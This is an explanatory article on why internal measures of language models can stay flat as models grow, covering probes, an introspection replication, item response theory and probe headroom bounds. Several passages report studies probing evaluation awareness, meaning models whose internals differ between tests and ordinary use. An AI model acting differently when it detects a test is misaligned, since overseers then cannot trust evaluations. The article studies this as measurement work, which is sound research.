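# Flat Scaling Curves in Studies of AI Internals: Telling Too-Easy Tests from Real Limits

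## Six reasons why an internal measure can stay flat as models grow

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute on those numbers layer by layer. Interpretability researchers study this computation. For instance, they measure how accurately a simple classifier can recover a concept from a model's internal numbers. They get a scaling curve by plotting the score against model size or the computing power used in training, and some extend the curve to forecast models that nobody has built yet. A flat curve may mean that the ability behind the score has stopped growing, but it can also come from the test material, the scoring method or a shortage of data.

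In a 2026 replication experiment, 14 open-weight models (language models that anyone can download and inspect) copied out a sentence while the prompt told them to think about an unrelated word. The models ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Every model carried a trace of the word while it copied, and the strength of the trace showed no clear trend with size.

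### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how the content changes on the way up. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than which token stands there; by the last, a fixed matrix can convert it into scores for the next token. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Apart from some rescaling, the hidden state h at layer ℓ is

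h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms what is already at the position. An internal measure is any score that researchers compute from hidden states, or from interventions on them, rather than from the model's answers alone.

Many internal measures come from probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that predict some property of the text from a hidden state h. A linear probe predicts g(Wh + b). Researchers fit W and b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can use, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* against concluding from low accuracy that the property is absent, since the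 probe may be too weak.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on a text that has the property and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on a text without the property, substitutes the stored state at the same layer and position, and runs the remaining layers. If the output shifts towards the property, the model uses the information in that state.

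Forecasters study model internals because behaviour can give little warning of a new ability. Training loss, a measure of prediction error, often falls smoothly while an ability appears abruptly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) calls this a safety problem, since laboratories would like advance notice of new abilities. Hidden states sometimes change before behaviour does. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes recovered the correct output from training checkpoints at which the model could not yet produce it, on all eight tasks and at every model size. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers study a finished mechanism and then look for its beginnings in saved checkpoints.

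Others forecast from model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) probed 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters for evaluation awareness, meaning that hidden states differ between a test and ordinary use. It reported that the score follows a power law, growing as a fixed power of model size, and presented this as a way to forecast larger models. A reader can extrapolate a flat curve in the same way and forecast that the score will stay the same in larger models.

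### Thinking about one word while copying others

The copying experiment comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment tests whether models have some control over their internal states. The prompt gives the model a sentence to write and tells it to think about, say, aquariums while writing it. In the control condition, the prompt tells the model not to think about aquariums.

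Finding the word in the hidden states requires a concept vector, a direction that stands for the word. The replicators asked each model to talk about the word, took the hidden state just before the answer began, and subtracted the average of the states taken at the same point for the other words. They then fed each model the sentence as if it had written it, so that every model processed the same text. At each token, they computed the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the hidden state, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

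Every Claude model that Lindsey tested represented the word more strongly in the "think" condition than in the "don't think" condition. The gap was typically larger in less capable models.

The replicators also found the gap in every model they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, down to a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. The gap was much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word, for example by remarking that the user often thinks about it. To compare gaps across model sizes, the replicators needed a common scale, because a cosine gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in two models with different internal geometry. In Gemma 3, for example, a few vector components are so large that they dominate the cosine, and the replicators had to subtract an average hidden state before the results made sense.

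Their normalized score works as follows. For one word and one sentence, the gap at a layer is

gap = (average cosine under "think") − (average cosine under "don't think")

with both averages over the tokens of the sentence. For each word they took the layer where the gap peaks, divided the gap there by its standard deviation across 50 sentences, and averaged the results over 50 words. They searched for the peak at the same 19 relative depths in every model, so that deep models got no extra chances at a high value.

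Neither the Qwen nor the Gemma models showed a clear trend on this score, but the replicators noted that they had too few models per family to rule one out. Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide growth in the raw gap. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a larger one has a gap of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Both score 3, though the raw gap has doubled. Lindsey compared average cosine similarities directly, and this difference in method may partly explain why the trend fell in Claude but was flat in the open models.

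Because the effect is present in models below a billion parameters and does not grow with size, the replicators suspect a simple attention process, which Lindsey had already suggested. The instruction marks the tokens of the sentence as worth attending to, and attention then carries the word along. The models would not need metacognition, meaning a representation of their own thinking. The presence of the effect at 270 million parameters is decent evidence for that. The lack of a trend adds less evidence, because if marking tokens is enough for a full score, a larger model that also had some metacognition would score the same. The replicators say that confirming their explanation would require analyzing the attention circuits.

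### Six readings of the same line

1. The stimuli are too easy for all the models, and scores press against the top (a task ceiling).
2. The stimuli are too hard, and scores press against chance (a task floor).
3. The input or noise sets the limit: no readout could score higher, given what the stimuli contain or how much noise there is in the target.
4. The scores are not comparable across sizes, so that growth in the ability and a change in the scale cancel out.
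5. The study has too little data to show a trend that exists.
6. The ability has really stopped growing over the sizes studied (a capability limit).

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, and its results contain two flat stretches at different heights. The models were given six pairs of a name and a task, then some filler text, then a question about one of the names. A probe tried to recover the right task from the hidden state at the end. Guessing among the six gives an accuracy of 0.167. At the end of training, the probe's accuracy was close to that figure for the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. A researcher who tested only the two smaller models, or only the three larger ones, would have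 drawn a flat line and missed the increase between 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

Item response theory, which educational testers use to place question difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale, explains why stimuli that are too easy or too hard hide growth. A question that everyone or no one answers correctly gives almost no information about who is better. The choice of stimuli can also change the point in training at which an ability seems to appear. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applied one probing method to several datasets, changing nothing else, and found that the onset of moral distinctions in hidden states differed by 4,000 training steps between a standard and a compositional set.

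The copying experiment is not too hard, since even the smallest model shows the effect, but it could well be too easy. The prompt names the word outright, and a stronger trace of it would not improve the copying, so there is no obvious reason for a larger model to produce one. Harder variants exist, and when *measuring activation control in llms* tested 25 models, parameter count again did not seem to predict the overall score, though all 25 failed the same task.

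The Pythia plateau near 0.7 may leave little room for improvement, even though it is well short of 1. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning without two reference points: what a simple baseline already predicts, and the maximum score the full input would support. In one of its cases, that maximum fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the data had lost information, so a probe stuck at 0.45 would be almost perfect. Measurement noise can also lower the attainable score. In the copying experiment, for example, the concept vector is itself an estimate, and random error in it lowers the cosine whatever the model does.

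Comparisons between models go wrong most easily in the choice of layer. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness in Qwen 2.5 sat at 96 to 97 per cent of the depth in the 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models, but at 2 to 3 per cent in the 14 and 32 billion parameter models. A study that always probed near the top would have compared a small model's best layer with a layer far from the large model's best. Picking the best layer in each model fixes this but favours deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) checked how much this matters by probing twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and choosing the layer on separate data. It found that picking the peak had inflated accuracy by at most 0.019, a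 small effect in that study.

A curve may look flat because the study has too little data, and this is often the hardest of the six explanations to rule out. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared model sizes within four families of vision models on 18 datasets and found no significant effect of size on the gain from probing, with the caveat that comparing few sizes gives little statistical power. If a study has one score for each of four sizes, the scores have 24 possible orderings. Even a perfect rise from smallest to largest then gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, in an exact rank test, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

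Then there is the real limit. Curves that bend towards a fixed level are well known: *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) recounts earlier work in which the error of image probes followed a saturating power law,

error = a · C^(−b) + e

where C is training compute and e is an error that more compute does not remove. But a good fit does not settle where e comes from. It may reflect something the models cannot learn, or mislabelled images that no model could get right. A capability limit has no shape of its own on the plot, and a researcher can only argue for it by testing the other five readings and finding that they fail.

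### The argument from a flat line to a forecast

People who take a flat curve as a forecast seldom write the steps out. They run roughly like this:

1. If the ability rose, the score would rise.
2. The score means the same thing at every size.
3. The study was precise enough to see growth.
4. The sizes studied are a guide to later models.

So the ability will not grow.

A score stops reflecting ability when stimuli are too easy or too hard, when the input caps the score, or when a model can earn the score by some other route. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes this last point about tests of self-control, arguing that to show a model controls a state only it can access, the task must require information that is not explicit in the prompt. The copying task does not meet that standard, because the prompt contains the word. Its score also measures only the peak of the trace, not whether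 the trace fades in later layers. In the newer Claude models, Lindsey saw the trace fade to baseline by the final layer, whereas in the older ones it persisted to the end. The replicators saw the same fading most clearly in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen models they ran. So something may well change with size in these models that the score does not measure.

A score computed with the same formula can mean different things at different model sizes. If the best layer changes, or if the gap is divided by a spread that grows with it, two models with unequal abilities can get the same score. The data may also be too imprecise to rule out growth. "No clear trend" across a few models per family is compatible with either no growth or a fair amount of it, as the replicators acknowledge in their caveat.

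Even if a measurement is perfect, extrapolating from it to later models fails if the ability appears only above some size, as the probe results on the two smallest Pythia models show, or if later models differ in training as well as in size. In the Tulu models, one stage of training on preference data shrank the think/don't-think gap at both sizes tested, with the parameter count unchanged. Extrapolating from a rising curve is no safer. Manek retested the evaluation-awareness power law with more sizes per family, though partly in different families, and scored the probes by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues had left out of their main analysis because of anomalous results and possible contamination, the score rose to 0.792 at 3 billion,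 fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Extrapolating from the sizes up to 3 billion would have given the wrong forecast for 7 billion.

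## Difficulty and ability on one scale: item response theory

An accuracy of 90 per cent can come from an able model or from easy questions. Item response theory separates ability from difficulty. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every item (a stimulus with its scored response) a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and predicts each response from the difference between them. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the United States, Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum developed versions with more parameters, which Birnbaum set out in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick.

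### From one parameter to three

In the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 0.88 when it is two units above. The model is equivalent to log(P/(1−P)) = θ − b, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Because P depends only on the difference between θ and b, adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero by convention, often at the average ability of the test-takers.

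To fit the item response model, researchers take a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item, and search for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with language models instead of students, using published results on six benchmarks with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. Newer models left out of the fit also scored lower on the items it ranked as harder. Human notions of difficulty matched the ranking poorly. The number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A researcher who picks stimuli because they look hard to a person may therefore misjudge how hard they are for models.

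The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.88 when a = 2, compared with 0.73 when a = 1. When a is near zero, the item hardly separates strong from weak test-takers at any ability level.

On multiple-choice tests even a hopeless test-taker gets some answers right. The three-parameter model handles this with a guessing parameter, c, the lowest value that the curve approaches:

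P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c is often near 0.25. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds with probability 0.625 and not 0.5.

Estimating more parameters requires more data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three versions to about 100 language models on translated benchmarks. On a mathematics set in eleven languages, the two-parameter fits agreed moderately across languages on which items were difficult (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) and very little on which items discriminated well (0.19). Most scaling studies have far fewer than 100 models, so difficulty is the parameter most worth estimating in those studies.

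All three versions assume that a single ability lies behind the answers. They also assume that the items are independent, meaning that once θ is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Fifty rewordings of one question badly violate this assumption, because together they amount to little more than one item. Real benchmarks violate it less severely. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and the questions within a subject share topics, sources and format. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed what makes these questions hard and put the effective sample size closer to 57 than to 14,042. The theory also assumes that a more able model is never less likely to answer an item correctly than a less able one, because the logistic curve only rises.

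### Steady growth, flat score

Consider two hypothetical groups of five models, each ordered by increasing size. In the first group, ability grows by exactly one unit at each step, while in the second it stops growing at θ = 2.5. Both groups are tested on a set of easy items (b = −1) and a set of hard items (b = 3), all with a = 1 and no guessing.

| Model | θ, steady growth | Easy items | Hard items | θ, real plateau | Easy items | Hard items |
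|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

On the easy items, the growing models gain 0.07 at the first step and 0.004 at the last, although the step in ability is the same. The slope of the curve explains this. Differentiating the two-parameter formula gives

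dP/dθ = a · P(1 − P)

which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and a = 1, but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. Near the top, equal steps in ability produce ever smaller steps in the score, and the result is a task ceiling.

Plotting log-odds instead of accuracy would straighten the curve in principle, since the log-odds of the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. But the largest model gets only about one easy item in 400 wrong, so it has a 78 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 such items, and the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite.

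The easy items also do little to distinguish models that keep improving from models that have plateaued. The two sets end at 0.998 and 0.97, a gap of less than three points, which a 100-item test can easily miss. On the hard items, they end at 0.88 and 0.38. The plateau at 0.38 is far from either bound, and one more unit of ability would have raised the score to 0.62. A flat line there is evidence that ability has stopped growing, provided nothing else caps the score.

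It is evidence only if the items are of similar difficulty, though. Suppose that half the items have b = −5 and half have b = 10. The five growing models then get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, and their average stays between 0.499 and 0.503. The curve is flat in the middle of the range because every item is too easy or too hard to show much improvement. A spread like this is plausible. When Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter model to 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU, abilities ran from −2.0 to 3.1 and difficulties from −5.0 to 7.1. An average over items like these can hide a ceiling and a floor at once, so a researcher has to check the results for individual items.

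### Item information and the standard error

The slope gives the movement of the score but leaves out its noise. Item information combines the two in one number. For a single response x, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the log-likelihood of an ability θ is

ℓ = x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)

Under the two-parameter model, its first derivative with respect to θ is a(x − P), and its second derivative is −a²P(1 − P). The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. A sharp peak pins the ability down and a flat one leaves it open, so the information in one item is

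I = a²P(1 − P)

If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(ΣI).

A model at θ = 4 succeeds on an item with b = −1 with probability 0.993, so with a = 1 the item provides information of about 0.0066. An item with b = 4 provides 0.25, the maximum. A hundred of the easy items give a standard error of about 1.2 units, which is larger than the step from one model to the next in the example, while a hundred matched items give 0.2. A researcher would need about 3,760 easy items to reach 0.2. The figure of 1.2 also understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes the model makes a reasonable number of errors. A model at θ = 4 answers all hundred easy items correctly about half the time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is then infinite.

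A large study with badly matched items can therefore measure ability no more precisely than a small one. The loss of precision is greatest for the largest models, whose growth is in question. On the same hundred easy items, the standard error is 0.3 units at θ = 1 and 2.0 at θ = 5. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each new item to be informative at the current estimate of ability.

Guessing makes the floor worse than the ceiling. For the three-parameter model, Dhar and colleagues give the information as

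I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

The squared term shrinks quickly as P approaches c, because a right answer from a weak model is then more likely to be luck. With a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| θ − b | Information without guessing | Information with c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.033 |

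Items three units too hard are as useful as items three units too easy if there is no guessing, but only about a sixth as useful if there are four options to guess from.

Guessing can also create false patterns. Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as science and mathematics questions required longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy seemed to fall more steeply for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But responses simulated with a 25 per cent guessing rate and no such difference between models produced a correlation of −0.90. Weak models already score close to 25 per cent, so harder questions can't lower their accuracy much further, and their slopes look flat. Once the statistical model of the responses included guessing, only a small difference between strong and weak models remained.

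### A reported ceiling at 20 per cent

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 per cent as model size increased from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Across the same OPT models, accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent. Marín concludes that these families improve little on knowledge-intensive tasks beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters, but leaves open whether the architecture is the cause.

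Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, which is the bottom of the scale, and OPT's flat line is below it. A model that guesses on 250 questions gets 62.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The reported scores for OPT run from 19.2 to 20.4 per cent, or 48 to 51 right answers. Each score is only about two standard deviations below chance, but their closeness is more unusual. Seven models that guessed independently would typically differ by about 18 right answers between best and worst. The seven OPT models differ by three, so they almost certainly gave much the same answers.

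A shared preference for one answer letter would explain this, since a model that always picks B gets only the questions whose answer is B right. Weak models do behave like this. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), GPT-2 was nearly always right when the answer was A and nearly always wrong otherwise. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, found the strongest letter preferences in models that scored at chance and in base models, which have learned only to predict text. However, the preferred letter varied from model to model, and Marín gives no breakdown by letter, so a shared preference in OPT and Pythia remains a plausible guess.

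Marín also doesn't describe how a model's output was turned into an answer, and the method matters a great deal for models this weak. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) scored the same models in two ways. In one, the model sees all four options and has to produce a letter. In the other, called cloze, the researcher gives the model each answer text in turn and picks the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length. On the whole of MMLU, two Pythia models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters got 26.5 and 25.4 per cent by letter, but 31.1 and 37.7 per cent by cloze. The letter scores missed the larger model's greater knowledge. Answering by letter seems to be a separate skill. During the training of one OLMo model, letter scores stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, while cloze scores were already informative, and then rose sharply.

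The smaller OPT models' MMLU scores were also flat at chance, but further training or a larger model raised them. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports that models with 1.3 and 30 billion parameters scored 23.5 and 24.2 per cent without worked examples. After further training on 1,991 tasks phrased as instructions, the 30-billion model scored 46.3 per cent, so its size and architecture had not limited its earlier score. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original models scored 25.9 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters, 26.1 at 30 billion and 34.2 at 175 billion, so a forecast from the first two scores would have missed the rise.

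These comparisons show that, in these same model families, a flat line at chance is compatible with growing knowledge. They don't prove that mathematical knowledge grew in Marín's models, because none of them isolates mathematics and instruction training may have taught the models new material as well as the format.

Marín's main evidence against a simple floor is that cross-entropy loss fell by 31 per cent, from 3.1 to 2.1, while accuracy did not change. Marín reads this as models growing more confident in wrong answers. If the loss refers to the answer letter, however, 3.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.045 on the right letter and 2.1 to 0.12. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four letters and put none elsewhere would have a loss of only 1.39. The whole drop could instead come from models learning to reply with one of the four letters without getting better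 or worse at choosing among them.

The paper also contains scores that don't fit its flat line. In a separate experiment, Marín copied attention patterns between two OPT models, which had scored 0.500 and 0.438 on MMLU beforehand. Both scores, and the 0.188 that one model scored afterwards, are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of about 16 questions. Even on a test that short, a model with a true accuracy of 20 per cent would rarely get half the questions right.

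A tempting wrong answer can also push a score below chance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, split MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so overall accuracy stayed flat. One hard question asks which way heat does *not* flow. Smaller models gave the right option, D, a probability of 0.18 and gave a higher probability to an option that would be correct without the "not".

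If that is the usual mechanism, it breaks the assumption that success always rises with ability. But Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them, which guarantees that the hardest group starts low. A preference for certain answer letters may also contribute. Their example of an easy question is about what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. A weak model seems unlikely to know this, but the right answer is A, so a model could get it right by favouring that letter.

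A flat line near chance puts an upper limit on ability but doesn't show whether ability is rising, falling or standing still. For items with b = 3, a = 1 and c = 0.25, a three-unit rise in ability, from −3 to 0, raises accuracy only from 0.252 to 0.286. On 250 questions the standard error of each score is about 0.027, so the rise would be very hard to detect. A score at chance on such items puts ability at least roughly 2.7 units below their difficulty. Scores of 20 per cent don't fit a curve with c = 0.25, which is a reason to suspect the answer format before the model.

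Marín's result does support the practical conclusion that, among these models and with this test method, larger models answer these questions no better than smaller ones. But the result is a task floor, and "capability ceiling" is the wrong name for it. Probes have the same problem. The two small Pythia models whose probes scored near chance in the name-and-task experiment could have differed a good deal in ability without a difference in their scores.

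### Does one ability describe a language model?

The evidence from benchmark scores mostly favours a strong common factor, though critics object that language models don't have one ability. They argue that a model may improve at recalling facts but not at reasoning, and that a single θ would not separate the two. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found support for one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks.

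Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The 64 per cent figure is based on four models, far too few to settle the matter. Ceilings may also have contributed to the drop. Krakauer notes that when all the top models nearly max out a benchmark, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

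Paquin and Jain have much more data and a sharper test. They gave each of their 1,000 models two abilities, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, using subject groups that MMLU's designers had fixed in advance. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-ability version clearly predicted held-out answers better, but it raised the log-likelihood by only 243.6 over some 700,000 answers, or about 0.0003 per answer. For most models, one number does nearly as well as two. The exceptions tended to be models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did better at science and mathematics than their other scores would suggest.

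The common factor may also be weaker evidence of a single ability than it seems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age, even though they aren't one ability. Similarly, in a set of models from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, everything that grows with size will correlate. A single factor will therefore fit well even if one of the abilities behind it levels off in the largest models, which is what a scaling study is meant to detect.

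So a good one-factor fit across a whole leaderboard doesn't justify using a single θ for a scaling curve. A narrow set of items about one concept is safer than a broad benchmark, and the design that Paquin and Jain used can check either one. In that design, the researcher divides the items into groups before looking at any results, fits one model with a single ability and another with one ability per group, and compares how well the two models predict held-out answers. If the abilities diverge only among the largest models, the average over all items can stay flat while one of the abilities is still growing.

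## How high a probe score can go on a given set of inputs

A right-or-wrong test has fixed bounds, at chance and at 1. A probe score often has much less room than that.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe's R², the share of the target's variance it predicts, was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. How deeply the laboratory had sequenced each cell, a purely technical detail, already predicted the target with an R² of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The full data would support an R² of about 0.97 on both. The probe covered 57 per cent of the distance between these bounds on the first dataset and 52 per cent on the second, so it did nearly as well on the second as on the first, despite the much lower score.

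### Baseline, maximum and headroom

To calculate the bounds, the researcher picks a target T and a restricted part of the input, O, which leaves out whatever the model should have to work out for itself. The full input is I. The surface baseline is the best R² that anyone could reach from O, and the attainable maximum is the best R² from I:

baseline = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

maximum = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

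Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E averages it over the inputs. A model computes its hidden states from the input, so they can't contain more information about the target than the input does, and no probe can beat the maximum except by luck on a small test set. (The noise ceiling in brain research is a similar limit that comes from noise in the target.) The difference between the two bounds is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

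U = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the simple features, and one with U = 1 predicts the target as well as the input allows. Garg calls the bounds the floor and the ceiling, and uses accuracy instead of R² when the target is a category.

Headroom can vanish from either end. Suppose the target depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the model has to infer from the rest of the input. If the target barely changes with Z, then O predicts it almost as well as the full input does, and the baseline rises to meet the maximum. A probe for the location of "Iowa's Dallas County" has this problem, because the name gives away the state. If the rest of the input reveals little about Z, no one can infer it, and the maximum falls to meet the baseline. The bare name "City Hall" is an example, since many towns have one. Garg proves a bound for each case:

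headroom ≤ E[L² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · MI / (2 · Var(T))

L is the steepest rate at which the target changes with Z, M is the most that Z can change the target, and MI is the mutual information between Z and the rest of the input given O. When either right-hand side is close to zero, the scaling curve can barely rise above the baseline, however large the models get.

### Flat on one dataset, rising on another

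Garg tested the method on a task for which both bounds can be calculated exactly. Small transformers, with 3,300 to 794,000 parameters, learned to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. For each of 32 studies, the model received the reported effect and its sampling variance σ², the variance due to limited sample size. The true effects also differed between studies, with a variance τ² that was not in the input. A study's ideal weight is 1/(σ² + τ²), so a good model has to infer τ² from how widely the reported effects scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The restricted input O contained only the sampling variances.

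Garg then switched to data in which sampling noise dominates. The attainable maximum R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The headroom between them shrank mostly because the reported effects now contained less information about τ². On the largest model, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the headroom it recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score does not indicate that the model's representation had broken down.

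Garg gives the share only for the largest model, but the bounds depend on the data, not the model, so the same arithmetic works for the smaller models. The table leaves out the smallest model, which did not learn the target reliably.

| Parameters | R², original data | Share of headroom | R², shifted data | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
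| 200,000 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 794,000 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

On the original data, a 31-fold increase in model size changes the score by 0.04, about as much as scores vary between repeated training runs of one model (standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05). A researcher with only this data would have reported a plateau. On the shifted data, the same models' scores rise from 0.29 to 0.40, and their share of the headroom rises from 0.53 to 0.82.

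The maximum possible score was 0.82, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain that plateau. A likelier cause is that a better estimate of τ² would barely have improved the models' predictions. On the original data, all four models had prediction errors within 3 per cent of those of an ideal estimator that knows τ². On the shifted data, their errors were 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal, which left more room for differences between models to show.

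Garg concludes that the data lost information and the representation did not. That is true of the largest model, but less clearly of the smaller ones. In the 26,000-parameter model, the share fell from 0.73 to 0.53, so part of the drop in its score came from information lost in the representation.

### Four published probes against the text alone

Garg also calculated baselines for four well-known claims about what language models represent. These baselines come from text features such as short runs of letters, or from simple summaries of the moves in a game, and need no language model. The maximum is set at 1 throughout.

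| Target | Baseline | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (7 / 70 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| New York City places (7 / 70 billion) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello board, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, number comparisons to translations (13 / 70 billion) | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
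| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The place scores come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from the hidden state at the last token of its name. For world places, R² rose from 0.881 to 0.896 to 0.911 as Llama-2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The unexplained variance fell by a quarter, from 0.119 to 0.089, although the curve looks nearly flat. Spelling accounts for a good deal of the score but leaves enough room for improvement with model size to show.

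The New York scores rose much more steeply, from 0.219 to 0.359. Gurnee and Tegmark took the largest model's relative success there as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. But the spelling baseline is 0.33 (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.37), probably because the names often contain boroughs and numbers. The smallest model's score is below that interval, and the largest model's is within it. A larger model that merely kept more of the spelling in its hidden states would produce the same rise, so a rising curve needs a baseline as much as a flat one does. Gurnee and Tegmark's robustness check also provides little evidence for a detailed city map. When they trained the probe without places from one borough and tested it on that borough, the largest model's error was 0.43, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5.

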